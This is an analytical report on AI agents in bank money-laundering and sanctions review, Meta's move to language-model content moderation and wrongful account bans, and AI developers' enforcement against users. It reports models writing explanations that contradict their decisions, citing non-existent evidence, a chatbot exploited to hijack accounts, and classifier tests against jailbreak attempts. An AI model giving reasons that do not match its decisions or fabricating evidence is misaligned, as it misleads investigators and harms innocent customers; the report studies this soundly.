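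On 18 October 2022 the Trade and Industry Appeals Tribunal, the highest Dutch court for such cases, ruled for bunq on this point. Allen & Overy's *Bunq decision leaves room for financial institutions to tailor Customer Due Diligence* explains that the law requires a bank to establish the purpose of an account but does not specify how. Vixio's *'A Historic Day'* quotes the tribunal's reason, that the law "has open standards". The tribunal also found that bunq had broken other rules by not properly investigating where customers' money came from and not obtaining the required approvals before accepting people in prominent public positions. DNB's *Response to Tribunal ruling in bunq case* (2022) adds a third failing, in identifying the real owners of companies.

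The ruling gave Dutch banks some freedom in how they look for suspicious customers, but they still have to account for what they do with each alert. In May 2025 DNB fined bunq €2.6 million over four high-risk customers whose alerts it had not followed up properly between January 2021 and May 2022. According to DNB's *Fine for bunq B.V. for insufficient customer due diligence* (2025), the bank could not show why it had reported some transactions but not similar ones. DNB rejected bunq's objection in October 2025, and bunq appealed the next month. Banks are now giving AI agents the work of following up alerts and explaining the results.

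### From a score to an agent

A machine-learning score helps an analyst decide which alerts to open first, but the analyst still has to look up the customer, work out what happened and write down the reasons. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a system for finding money mules, people who let criminals pass money through their accounts. One model scores customers, another step identifies what raised the score, and a language model turns the result into a short narrative for the analyst. The system raised 302 alerts a month, compared with 211 from the bank's rule-based reports, and its developers say a larger share of its alerts proved worthwhile. Analysts said the narratives pointed out warning signs they might not normally monitor.

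A compliance agent also takes over looking up information. The table applies the design tested in *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (Torres, Cheng and Hu, 2026) to the case of the office worker from the second section. His three cash deposits looked like structuring, and he had sent the money from each one to an unfamiliar company the next day.

| Step | What the agent does with this alert | Who decides |
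|---|---|---|
| Gather | Collects the deposits, the transfers, his occupation and salary, any earlier alerts, and news about him and the company | The agent |
| Compare | Sets these facts beside the bank's policy and written descriptions of laundering patterns, and finds that they fit structuring | The agent |
| Explain | Writes its reasoning, cites a record for each statement, and lists what is missing, such as the source of the cash | The agent |
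| Recommend | Proposes dismissing the alert, watching the account or escalating | The agent proposes |
| Close or escalate | Passes on the file, or closes the alert itself | An investigator, or the agent if the bank allows it |
| Draft the SAR | Turns the reasoning into a narrative | An investigator edits it and the bank's compliance staff decide whether to file |

Torres and colleagues also check whether the agent's written reasons had anything to do with its decision. They change one fact and run the alert again. If the agent called the next-day transfers decisive, removing them should make its recommendation milder.

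Two commercial products differ in who closes an alert. FIS, which runs core systems for thousands of financial institutions, is building an agent with Anthropic's Claude models. In FIS's announcement (2026), Anthropic's head of financial services promises that "every decision stays with the investigator". Nasdaq Verafin sells software for detecting financial crime. Its *Agentic AI Workforce* describes a setting called auto-dispositioning, which lets the agent decide alone whether to clear an alert or send it to a person. The company's anti-money-laundering agent currently handles cash structuring, so a bank could let it close an alert like the office worker's.

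An agent that can only clear alerts cannot penalize an innocent customer by itself, though its mistakes let launderers through. The risk to innocent customers comes later, when an investigator opens a file that already contains a finished case for escalation. The bank's records won't show where the office worker got his cash, so someone still has to ask him. FIS says investigators spend most of their time assembling evidence, so an agent could free them to ask more customers about their money, or the bank could use the saving to employ fewer investigators.

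### What banks and vendors have measured

Most reported results from banks that use the agents come from the banks themselves or from the companies that sell the agents. First National Bank of Omaha (FNBO), which has $34.6 billion in assets, says that agents halve the time it takes to research fraud, sanctions and money-laundering alerts (Crosman, 2026, *How FNBO uses agentic AI to investigate financial crime*). The vendor's case study, Nasdaq Verafin's *FNBO Seizes the Agentic AI Advantage*, claims the 50% saving only for sanctions alerts and for the closer checks that banks make on riskier customers. Both figures measure time, so they don't show whether the decisions got better or worse.

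FNBO's head of AML compliance also says that in the bank's own checks, the agents identified "100% of cases requiring further review". This claim about quality is more useful because it concerns the cases an agent might miss. But the vendor does not give the number of cases, and the bank's own reviewers presumably decided which ones needed more work. If they checked 30 such cases, a perfect score would still be compatible with a true miss rate of almost 10%.

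Nasdaq Verafin says over 650 institutions are already seeing results from its agents, and that its sanctions agent cuts alert review work by "up to 90%". A credit union it quotes reports a 50% cut in review time. The 650 figure does not separate institutions that let agents close alerts alone from those that use them only to collect evidence, so it is a poor measure of how much the software now decides.

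The FIS agent was still in development when the company announced it in May 2026, with BMO and Amalgamated Bank among the first institutions involved and a wider release planned for the second half of the year. FIS promised to cut investigations from "hours to minutes" and, elsewhere in the same announcement, from days to minutes, so these are goals rather than measured results. FIS will evaluate the agent on cost per case, the amount of low-value manual work and review time, all of which measure savings. The company also promises fewer false positives and better reports, but did not include either among these measures.

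Drafting reports is a common use of AI in this field, and UNC School of Law (2026) includes it in its teaching slides on AML compliance. In *Co-Investigator AI* (2025), six investigators at a financial technology company rated AI-written drafts as 70% complete on average, and 87% complete for some types of crime. They estimated a time saving of 61%. These ratings are opinions about drafts, and six people are too few to show how many errors a busy investigator would leave in.

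### Tests by outsiders

Researchers can test sanctions screening more easily than money-laundering review. The government lists of people and firms that banks must not serve are public, so a researcher can invent test customers and know which ones should be flagged. In *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?*, Allen and Hatfield (2025), both on the staff of the Federal Reserve Board, compared language models from four developers with "fuzzy matching", the standard software that measures how similar two spellings are. They tested each model on 2,756 pairs of company names or addresses. On average, the larger models raised 92% fewer false alarms than the best fuzzy method and found 11% more true matches. They were also more than 10,000 times slower, so the researchers suggest using them only for doubtful cases.

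The test left out names of individuals, which people transliterate in many ways. *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* (Huyut, 2026) covers these names. Huyut, who works for a Turkish bank, took 7,103 entries for people on the British and EU lists and created 12,200 fictional customers. Of these, 1,200 were listed people with altered spellings or slightly wrong birth dates, and the rest were innocent, many with similar names. Three language models small enough for a bank to run itself reviewed the alerts raised by screening software. A written policy allowed them to clear a customer only if the birth date clearly conflicted with the list or the name was really a different one. Huyut also applied a simple rule, which could check dates but not judge names, to the same alerts.

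| Reviewer | Innocent customers escalated, of 1,653 with alerts | Listed people wrongly cleared, of 1,097 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rule | 298 | 0 |
| DeepSeek model | 206 | 21 |
| Qwen model | 86 | 24 |
| Gemma model | 7 | 17 |

The models cleared many innocent customers, and Gemma cleared nearly all of them. But each model also cleared between 1.5% and 2.2% of the listed people, and a bank breaks the law if it serves even one listed person. Huyut had preregistered a test of whether the models' miss rates were at most two percentage points higher than the rule's. The models passed only because a programming error had given 21 of the listed people birth dates that conflicted with the list, so the rule had correctly cleared them. The table excludes those 21 people, and without them every model fails. Huyut found the error after the analysis and reported both results, which makes the rest of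 the study easier to trust.

The screening software made a larger mistake before any model reviewed an alert, finding only 69% of listed people whose Arabic names had a Turkish spelling. A better reviewer could not catch the rest, because the software raised no alerts for them.

Huyut concludes that banks should use a rule to check dates, use a model only for names, and have people sample the alerts that the model cleared, since that is where a listed person would be missed. This is the right approach for catching criminals, but innocent customers are harmed by the alerts that a model escalates, so a bank that wants to protect them needs to sample those too.

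Torres and colleagues used artificial transaction data to study money laundering, because banks do not publish real cases. The table shows how well each method identified the alerts that deserved escalation and how often the language models cited evidence that did not exist.

| Method | Precision | Share of suspicious alerts escalated | Citations to non-existent evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 18% | 78% | Not applicable |
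| Machine learning on transaction networks | 46% | 71% | Not applicable |
| Language model alone | 31% | 60% | 38% |
| Language model with retrieved evidence | 49% | 73% | 4% |
| The same, with altered-fact checks | 53% | 75% | 2% |

A language model given only the alert did worse than ordinary machine learning. It did better when the system had to collect records first and cite them. The ranking is plausible, but the percentages may not carry over to a bank because simulated launderers follow programmed patterns, while real ones adapt.

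Averages like these can also hide a weakness on one rule. *ReguSim* (2026) tested models as monitors of share-trading rules. In one set-up, Anthropic's Claude Fable wrongly accepted 6 of 32 trades that broke a rule in the category labelled "insufficient", but none of the 64 that broke rules on next-day resale or on trading halts. In another set-up, it accepted 18 of the 32. A bank would need error rates for each type of alert, measured on the system it runs.

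### What American regulators propose to reward

On 7 April 2026 FinCEN proposed new requirements for AML programmes, and the OCC, the FDIC and the NCUA issued matching proposals alongside it. Under FinCEN's version, a bank that has set up a proper programme would face penalties for running it badly only if the failure was "significant or systemic". According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, FinCEN would also have to consider whether a bank produces "demonstrable outputs" with innovative methods, including "effective use of artificial intelligence". FinCEN says a bank that experiments responsibly with new technology will not face a higher risk of a penalty solely for using it.

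None of these rules was in force by late October 2026, when Morrison Foerster still described them as proposals. The Federal Reserve had added its own proposal in July. FinCEN plans to allow 12 months between issuing a final rule and putting it into effect, so even a rule issued in December 2026 would not apply until December 2027.

The proposal would not have excused TD Bank for its unmonitored payments, because FinCEN's examples of serious failure include systems that miss "material volumes or types of transactions". It might also be stricter on agents than it looks. A model that misreads birth dates in a particular way repeats the mistake in every such alert, which can reasonably be called a systemic failure, while an analyst who misreads one date makes a single mistake. A bank that uses agents must still name an AML officer in the United States who is responsible for the programme.

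The proposal has no measure of wrong accusations. FinCEN would have to weigh general policy goals, including service to people with little access to banking. But a bank can most easily show that its AI is effective by pointing to the suspicious customers the AI found, because innocent customers who were left alone leave it with no output to show an examiner.

### What happens when review is cheap

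The invented bank in the first section had a detector that caught 90% of launderers and flagged 2% of innocent customers. Suppose agents make review so cheap that the bank lowers its alert threshold. The detector now catches 98% of launderers and flags 10% of innocent customers, while the reviewer's accuracy stays the same.

| | Alerts | Launderers sanctioned | Innocent customers sanctioned | Precision |
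|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original threshold, reviewer clears 95% of false alerts | 20,880 | 810 | 999 | 45% |
| Lower threshold, same reviewer | 100,880 | 882 | 4,995 | 15% |
| Lower threshold, reviewer clears 99% | 100,880 | 882 | 999 | 47% |
| Original threshold, reviewer clears 99% | 20,880 | 810 | 200 | 80% |

The lower threshold catches 72 more launderers but drops 3,996 more innocent customers, or about 55 for each extra launderer. At the first section's rates of $10,000 in fines for each missed launderer and $100 in lost profit for each innocent customer dropped, the bank saves $720,000 and loses $399,600, which leaves $320,400 to pay for 80,000 more reviews. The bank therefore still gains if each review costs less than about $4. No human analyst can study a case for that amount, but an agent probably can, since Huyut's models processed only about 700 tokens, or some 500 words, for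 each alert.

The lower threshold prevents $720,000 worth of laundering but costs the extra innocent customers about $8 million, at $2,000 each. The bank could help customers instead by keeping its original threshold and spending the savings from cheap review on more careful decisions. With a reviewer that cleared 99% of false alerts, only 200 innocent customers would lose their accounts, but the bank would save just $80,000, a quarter of what it gains from the lower threshold.

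The regulators' proposal could change the bank's decision. If it reduced the expected fine for a missed launderer below $5,550, the bank would lose money by lowering the threshold even if reviews were free. Credit for visible results from AI would give the bank a reason to lower it.

A bank may also raise more alerts because its detector has improved, in which case precision need not fall. The money mule system raised 43% more alerts than the rules, and its developers report that the alerts were better. An outsider who sees only that alerts have increased cannot tell whether the bank has improved its detector or lowered its threshold.

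### Deference to the machine

The process in the example depends on the reviewer, but people who review a machine's work may stop checking it, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels that an AI system had suggested. They were less likely to correct a wrong label when doing so took extra effort, or when they thought well of AI. Investigators have a similar incentive to accept a finished draft, because rejecting it means doing the research again.

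The evidence of automation bias is weaker for professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), a review of research on AI explanations, found nine studies that detected the bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers paid by the task, who had little reason to care about the answer. Experts doing something close to their real job showed much less bias, or none. Bank investigators are experts, so they may be less prone to it than the online workers were. But they also work through long queues of mostly false alerts and rarely learn which of their decisions were wrong. If the reviewer in the example deferred to the software and cleared only 80% of false alerts, the lower threshold would lead the bank to sanction 19,980 innocent customers.

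Some designs reduce over-reliance on AI agents. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research showing that explanations can make people rely on a machine too much, unless checking its answer is easier than doing the task alone. FIS's promise to link each conclusion to its source data should help by making conclusions easier to check. Asking people to decide before they see the machine's answer also reduces over-reliance, but it gives up much of the time the agent saves, so banks that bought the agent to save time will be reluctant to do it. Karataev (2026), in *Adding AI to money-laundering compliance introduces new risks*, argues that success now depends on recognising when not to trust what the machine produces. Vendors advertise the time their agents save, which does not help with this.

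### The same mistake at every bank

A customer whom one bank wrongly rejects can usually try another. Suppose each bank's reviewer wrongly rejects 5% of the innocent customers it examines. If three banks make their mistakes independently, the chance that all three reject the same innocent customer is 1 in 8,000. If all three give the same facts to the same model, the chance is close to 1 in 20. Sharing a model also helps launderers, because a pattern the model misses at one bank will get past it at the others.

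*Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises an economic version of this argument, which Kleinberg and Raghavan made in 2021. A shared scoring system can look like the best choice to each firm but leave society worse off than several less accurate judges whose errors are independent. Banks could face this problem even if they choose different products, because those products may rely on the same underlying model. FIS also plans to use its platform for customer onboarding and credit decisions, so a single misjudgment could affect a person's dealings with several parts of the same bank.

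Using models from different developers may help less than expected. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, on 568 forecasting questions. The correlations were between 0.74 and 0.82, where 1 would mean that the errors moved together perfectly. These figures somewhat overstate the danger, because any two competent forecasters will miss the same surprising events. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that the amount of excess agreement researchers find between models depends on whether they account for some questions being harder than others. Forecasting is also very different from reading bank records.

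Huyut's results are closer to the work that banks do, and more encouraging. The DeepSeek model's misses came mostly from treating small date differences as conflicts, while Gemma's came mostly from taking variant spellings for different names. A second model from a different developer would probably catch some of these errors. OpenSanctions, which maintains a database of sanctioned people and companies, already uses a second system when it merges duplicate entries. According to its *How LLMs are changing screening* (2026), one system makes a decision, another looks for evidence against it, and a person decides when they disagree. This method cannot catch an error that both systems make, so a bank should still have people check some of the cases where the two agree.

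### Reasons that read well and are wrong

The written explanation is meant to let an investigator or examiner check the decision, but a model can write a good explanation and then make a decision that the explanation does not support. The Qwen model wrongly cleared 24 listed people. For 17 of them, it correctly noted that the name and date were compatible with the list, then cleared them anyway. Reading the explanation alone would not reveal this kind of error, but software can easily catch it by comparing the assessment with the decision.

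False statements about the facts are harder to catch. In tests by Torres and colleagues, the language model working alone had an error rate of 11% for amounts, dates or thresholds and cited non-existent policy at a rate of 14%. With retrieved evidence and altered-fact checks, the rates fell to 3% and 2%. These checks confirm that a cited record exists and contains what the agent took from it, but not that it is about the right person. If the office worker shares his name with a convicted fraudster, a news search may return an article about the fraudster. The agent could then write that the customer has a fraud conviction and attach a genuine article that appears to prove it.

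Because SARs are confidential, the subject of one cannot see or dispute a false statement in it, as a person charged by the police usually can. The error stays in FinCEN's database, where other investigators may find it. If agents drafted all of the roughly 4.8 million SARs that firms now file each year, and 1% contained a false statement that nobody noticed, the database would gain about 48,000 reports with such errors each year.

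### Are human reviewers any better?

Defenders of agents can fairly reply that people are inconsistent too, and a customer's outcome should not depend on which analyst handles the file or how late in the day it is. FNBO's compliance head says investigators who gather information by hand from many systems start from different places, which makes their work less effective. DNB complained that bunq reported some transactions but not similar ones, which is the same weakness in a bank's overall process, whether people or software caused it.

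Consistency is valuable only if the decisions are right, since a consistent reviewer repeats its mistakes, but consistency also makes those mistakes easier to find. A bank can rerun an agent on last year's alerts, change one fact to see what happens, or give it a thousand invented customers whose status the bank knows. Testing human analysts this way is slow and expensive. Once a bank finds a fault in the agent, it can correct the fault for every customer at once.

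Nobody yet knows whether agents or human analysts make fewer mistakes on the same alerts. Huyut compared the models with rules, Torres and colleagues compared them with rules and machine learning, and Allen and Hatfield compared them with matching software, but none of these studies included human analysts. A bank that uses both agents and analysts could find out by adding invented cases of launderers and innocent customers to the ordinary queue and counting how many of each kind the agents and the analysts got wrong.

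## Meta hands moderation to language models, 2025 to 2026

Meta has published a direct comparison of AI and human content moderation, but banks have published no such comparison of their AI agents and analysts. Meta says that large language models make fewer mistakes than its human reviewers, and in 2026 it gave the models a large part of the reviewers' work. Over the same months, users who had lost their accounts complained that they could not reach a person at the company.

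### Learning from examples or working from the rule

To build a traditional classifier for hate speech, a company pays people to label many posts as allowed or forbidden, and engineers train the software until its scores match the labels. The classifier then gives each new post a score, such as 0.93, and the company removes posts above a threshold. The classifier doesn't use the written rule directly or give a reason for its score.

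A language model can apply a written rule directly. The company gives it the policy, the post and perhaps the surrounding conversation. The model returns a decision on whether the post breaks the policy, with a short explanation that the company can show to the user or a reviewer.

The difference between a trained classifier and a language model matters most when a rule changes. In March 2026 Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) announced that the company would remove content about Antifa and the conspiracy movement QAnon when a post also contained a sign of a threat. A classifier trained on the old definition would keep flagging the same posts until people had labelled new examples and engineers had retrained it. With a language model, the company could add the new paragraph to the model's instructions, test it on last month's posts and see within hours which decisions changed, though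 a badly worded paragraph would take effect just as quickly.

Meta's model probably combines the two approaches. The company first used Google's Gemini and then moved to its own model, trained on human moderators' decisions, according to RedUSERS's *Meta quiere moderar el 90% del contenido de sus redes con IA* (2026) ("Meta wants to moderate 90% of the content on its networks with AI"). Such a model may learn the moderators' habits, including their mistakes, and keep applying them after the rule's text has changed. Its explanations also need checking, since one of the models in Huyut's sanctions test often described a case correctly and then made a decision that contradicted the description.

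In *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), the Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its moderation decisions, lists better explanations, fewer wrongful removals and better moderation in neglected languages as possible gains from the technology. It also warns that the models struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language.

### What Meta tested

In December 2025, Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) mentioned a test in which language models outperformed the company's existing software and reviewers at spotting accounts impersonating celebrities. On 19 March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that it would introduce more advanced AI systems across its apps over the next few years, and gave some early results.

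| Task | Result | Compared with | What Meta left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult sexual solicitation | About twice as many violations found, with a rate of mistakes over 60% lower | Meta's review teams | The number of posts and both error rates |
| Scammers tricking people out of login details | 5,000 attempts a day found and stopped | Review teams, which had caught none of them | How many innocent users the system stopped |
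| Impersonation of celebrities | Over 80% fewer user reports about the most impersonated celebrities | Earlier reports | How many fan or parody accounts it closed |
| Advertisements with scams and other serious violations | Views down 7% | Views before the wider test | How many lawful advertisements it removed |

Only the solicitation result covers mistakes as well as violations found, and Meta does not define its "rate of mistakes". If the phrase means the share of removals that were wrong, the number of wrongful removals fell by less than 60%. Suppose the review teams removed 1,000 posts, 100 of them wrongly. A model that found twice as many violations, with an error rate 60% lower, would remove 1,800 posts correctly and 75 wrongly, which is a quarter fewer wrongful removals. That is still better than a company can do by moving a threshold.

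The average gain is much smaller. In July, Meta's spokesman Daniel Roberts said that the new tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations, according to The Next Web's *Meta's AI is deleting accounts* (2026). Meta repeated both figures in November as averages from its latest tests. In the example above, gains of that size would reduce wrongful removals from 100 to about 94, or to 87 if Meta was counting mistakes rather than measuring a rate. The models presumably did better on solicitation than on most other kinds of violation.

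Before Meta uses a model, staff compare its decisions with those of the most experienced reviewers, according to the company's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026). Meta promises to let AI take the lead only where it has consistently beaten the existing systems in every test. The standard is sensible, but outsiders cannot check whether Meta meets it. In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, the Board's four co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, urged Meta to publish its test results so that people could see how the models perform in different cultures and conflict zones.

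### How much human review has gone?

Most news reports repeat figures from a June 2026 Financial Times article, which relied on four people with knowledge of Meta's plans. They said that language models had taken over about 50% of human review requests that year, and that Meta might cut human review of some types of content by more than 90%. The change could save the company billions of dollars a year, according to a Chinese summary of the article, 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026) ("Meta reportedly replaces human reviewers with AI, models already handle 50% of requests").

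The 90% claim became broader as other outlets repeated it. The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026) limits the figure to "specific content formats" in its text but not in its headline. RedUSERS refers to 90% of the content on Meta's networks. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) applies the figure to staff in its headline, which is a different claim because the remaining work may take the longest.

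Meta's announcements give neither the 50% nor the 90% figure. In December 2025 the company promised "less human review" in areas that are easy to automate, and in March it said it would rely less on outside vendors, which include Accenture, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). The 50% figure is better supported because Hutchinson, citing Axios, attributes it to Meta. The 90% figure is best read as an unconfirmed target for part of the work. If half of the requests had moved to AI by June, the change was much faster than "over the next few years" had suggested.

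### The wrongful bans

Camille Hanson and her husband run an English-teaching business from Portugal, with nearly a million followers on Meta's apps. In March 2026 Meta flagged their accounts for deletion under its fraud rules. Hanson appealed, and a week later Meta rejected the appeal and told her she could not request another review. The Next Web, drawing on New York Times reporting, says that software decided the appeal. If so, Meta broke the European rule that platforms may not decide such complaints by automated means alone.

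Many account owners face accusations involving child exploitation material. Meta deleted the accounts of Athenia Rodney, who has run the group JuneteenthNY for 17 years, on those grounds after hackers took them over. She sent in identity documents, complained to the Federal Trade Commission and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn, but nothing worked until The New York Times contacted the company.

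A language model that read only the hackers' posts and the policy might well have reached the same verdict, because the posts may have broken the rule. Rodney needed Meta to notice that someone else had posted them. Meta's March announcement describes an AI system that did this in another case by connecting a login from a new place with a changed password and edits to the profile. Automation has also made hijacking easier. The Next Web reports that in May 2026 hackers used Meta's AI customer-service chatbot to attack 34,000 Instagram accounts.

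Even a very accurate system would make many false accusations of this kind. Meta (2026) says it removed 13 million pieces of child sexual exploitation content between October and December 2025, and found over 96% of them before anyone reported them. If 1% of those removals were mistakes, there would be 130,000 in three months, though many would involve the same accounts. The accused may also be unable to appeal, because Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* says people can appeal "unless there are extreme safety concerns".

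Meta replied that its older tools had banned all five accounts that the Times asked about. This is plausible, since Hanson lost her accounts in the same month that Meta announced the new systems. But the reply doesn't address appeals. In March Meta had also promised that people would make the final decision on appeals against account bans, but users kept reporting otherwise. Jasmine Ault of Toronto lost a 20-year-old Facebook profile and two Instagram accounts on 24 September 2026. Within minutes of appealing, she learned that her case was closed and that she could not appeal again, according to SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026), which relays reports by The Canadian Press and CBC. Meta told her only that her account "doesn't follow our rules", and she could get replies only from chatbots.

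A reviewer could hardly have studied Ault's case in a few minutes. Meta did not answer the reporters' questions about it, so her request may never have counted as an appeal under Meta's procedure, though the result for her was the same.

### The Oversight Board's first account case

On 4 June 2026 the Oversight Board ruled for the first time on a permanent ban. *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (2026) concerns an Instagram user with more than 70,000 followers who had posted two pictures of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. Meta chose the case and referred it to the Board, which agreed that the ban was correct. The threats were clear, so the case did not test how Meta treats people it has accused by mistake.

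The Board nevertheless used the case to examine the whole system. It found that Meta can permanently ban users either for accumulating too many strikes, which expire after a year, or for a single "egregious" violation. Meta explains these rules on several pages that are hard to tell apart and sometimes contradict each other. For example, a user may lose the right to post for 30 days after five strikes according to one page, and after ten according to another. A support chatbot that draws on those pages could give either answer.

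Meta does not temporarily suspend Instagram accounts for breaking its rules. It had restricted the user in this case ten times, but each time it blocked only livestreaming, which many people never use. The Board wanted penalties between a livestreaming block and a permanent ban, such as a period when the user can read but not post.

The Board received more than 750 public comments, largely from people who said Meta had banned them wrongly or without a clear explanation. Many said Meta had falsely accused them of posting child exploitation content, and some said it had rejected their appeals within moments. The Board calls these accounts anecdotal. Because the Board opened the case in January 2026, most of the accounts probably concern Meta's older systems, which supports the company's reply to the Times.

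The Board said all social media companies should tell users which rule they broke, whether software took part in the decision and whether a government asked for it. Companies should also let users explain themselves in writing and have people review borderline cases first. The Board said appeals should not "run the same decision through the same automated process". The same model given the same facts will usually repeat its first mistake, just as banks that share a model tend to make the same mistakes. A written explanation from the user adds new information, even if a model reviews the appeal.

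The Board can compel Meta to do very little about this. According to the Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions*, Meta must carry out the Board's case decisions, but this one only confirmed what Meta had already done. Because the case was a pilot, the Board made no formal recommendations, and Meta has committed to responding publicly to recommendations but not to principles. In a statement reported in MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process*, Meta welcomed the decision and promised an update after a review, but did not commit to any of the changes.

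The Board's charter does not currently let it hear users' appeals against account bans, although Arab News' *Meta 'supreme court' calls for clear rules on account bans* (2026) describes it as a last resort for banned users. Hanson, Rodney and Ault could have sent the Board a comment but could not have appealed to it.

On 2 December the Board took a second account case, also referred by Meta. Oversight Board's *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026) describes an Instagram account with a racial slur in its name, no posts, and a profile picture of leaders of the Iron Guard, a Romanian fascist movement. In this case a human reviewer, acting on two users' reports, made the finding that led to the ban. The Board said in June that it expected to make formal recommendations in later account cases, so Meta may soon have to respond publicly.

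### Can Meta's figures settle the dispute?

Since late 2025 Meta has published the precision of its removals, meaning the share that were correct by its own standard. It also publishes prevalence, an estimate of how often people see content that breaks a rule.

| | Late 2025 | Mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct removals, Facebook | Over 90% | About 91% |
| Correct removals, Instagram | Over 87% | About 92% |
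| Prevalence of adult nudity, Facebook | 0.10–0.11% | 0.07–0.08% |
| Prevalence of violent and graphic content, Facebook | 0.15–0.16% | 0.20–0.21% |
| Prevalence of violent and graphic content, Instagram | 0.09–0.10% | 0.14–0.15% |

The newer figures are from Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), which attributes the fall in nudity to language models and the rise in violent content to world events. On Instagram, the share of removals that were wrong fell by more than a third. Meta made more than 36.5 million wrongful removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025, according to Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*.

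Language models may have caused the improvement on Instagram, but Meta was already making fewer mistakes before it introduced them. After changing its policies in January 2025 to allow more speech, Meta had cut enforcement mistakes in the United States by more than 75% by mid-2025, according to its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025). A bug also briefly more than doubled the number of wrongful removals in late 2025.

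The prevalence figures are even harder to compare. In late 2025 Meta changed how it trained the reviewers who label its samples, and the measured prevalence of nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. The new training moved the figure by at least as much as the fall on Facebook that Meta credits to language models. In March 2026 Meta said it would use AI to help measure prevalence in its next reports, so it may now be using models to help evaluate the results of other models.

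Meta's employees give a much less favourable account. Some told The Guardian in November that "skeleton teams" remained, a few with half their former staff. They also said the AI often removed acceptable posts because it missed nuance, particularly in languages other than English (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). Meta answered with its 13% and 10% figures. Both accounts could be true. If 90% of the human reviewers' mistakes were in widely used languages and 10% were in smaller ones, and the models made 20% fewer mistakes in the first group but 50% more in the second, the models would still make 13% fewer mistakes overall.

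None of these figures covers bans. On its child endangerment page, Meta reports how much content it removed, how much users appealed and how much it restored, but not how many accounts it closed. The Board asked platforms to publish the number of bans under each rule, broken down by region and language. Those counts would still not show how many bans were wrong. To find out, Meta could draw a random sample of banned accounts, including those whose owners never appealed, and have outside experts judge each one without knowing whether a language model, an older classifier or a person had made the decision. The Board is well placed to ask for this because it has had early, confidential access to Meta's new system and plans to draw on it in a report for the whole industry.

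## AI developers police their own users, 2023 to 2026

The posts that Meta checks with language models are mostly visible to other people. AI developers also enforce rules on what people type to a chatbot in private, where there is usually nobody else to complain. Each developer's usage policy lists what customers may not do with its models, such as writing malware or planning violence. The policy is part of a contract, and the developer decides what counts as a breach. American law requires developers to report child sexual abuse material they find, but it has no general rule about users who write about shooting people.

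### Refusals, classifiers and account reviews

Enforcement starts in training, when the developer rewards the model for declining requests that break the policy and for answering those that only sound alarming, such as a novelist's question about poison. Classifiers, usually smaller models, then check the request and the answer and can block either. In early 2025 Anthropic tested its classifiers on 10,000 artificial attempts to extract forbidden answers. Claude alone failed to stop 86% of them, and Claude with the classifiers failed to stop 4.4%. Refusals in ordinary conversations rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in Anthropic's sample. A wrong refusal deprives the user of one answer, so developers can tolerate more mistakes when refusing requests than when closing accounts.

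Some misuse shows up only across many requests. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts, probably run from China, that were used to write social media posts under false identities. One group asked for comic strips about electricity prices based on a legitimate newspaper's reporting, a request that breaks no rule by itself. Investigators relied on the wider pattern, which included prompts in Chinese, a series of invented American characters and an uploaded work report about avoiding detection by platforms. The model had refused some requests, such as insults aimed at a Chinese dissident, and OpenAI then banned the accounts.

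The case is awkward because OpenAI was judging its own critics. The first group was criticising data centres, on which OpenAI's business depends. OpenAI linked the second to a network spreading claims, which it calls entirely false, that ChatGPT users' data had leaked. Deception about who is speaking is a reasonable ground for a ban, but outsiders cannot check the evidence. OpenAI found that most of the posts had attracted little or no attention.

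Developers pass suspicions to one another, as banks do. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) reports that the company began investigating a Cambodian scam operation after a lead from WhatsApp, and later shared further signals with other companies and the authorities. By October 2025, OpenAI had disrupted more than 40 networks in under two years (OpenAI 2025), but that count gives little indication of how many people lost accounts. Google's 2025 reports on misuse of its Gemini models also described particular groups, such as hackers working for foreign governments, but gave no total of closed accounts.

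### Eleven million bans

Anthropic does publish totals. Anthropic (2025) gave figures for the second half of 2024, and Anthropic (2026) brings them up to June 2026.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded | Share of bans overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% | 0.14% |
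| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% | 0.37% |

Bans rose almost eightfold in the last half-year, and appeals succeeded three times as often. Anthropic gives no reason for either change. A wider definition of bans might explain part of the earlier growth. Anthropic (2025) described bans as a response to breaches of its usage policy, and Anthropic (2026) added breaches of its terms of service and its rules on supported regions. The wider definition already applied to the previous period, so it cannot explain the jump in 2026. Fraudsters may have opened accounts in bulk, or Anthropic may have lowered its threshold for banning. The higher success rate of appeals fits a lower threshold better, though more lenient reviewers would also raise it.

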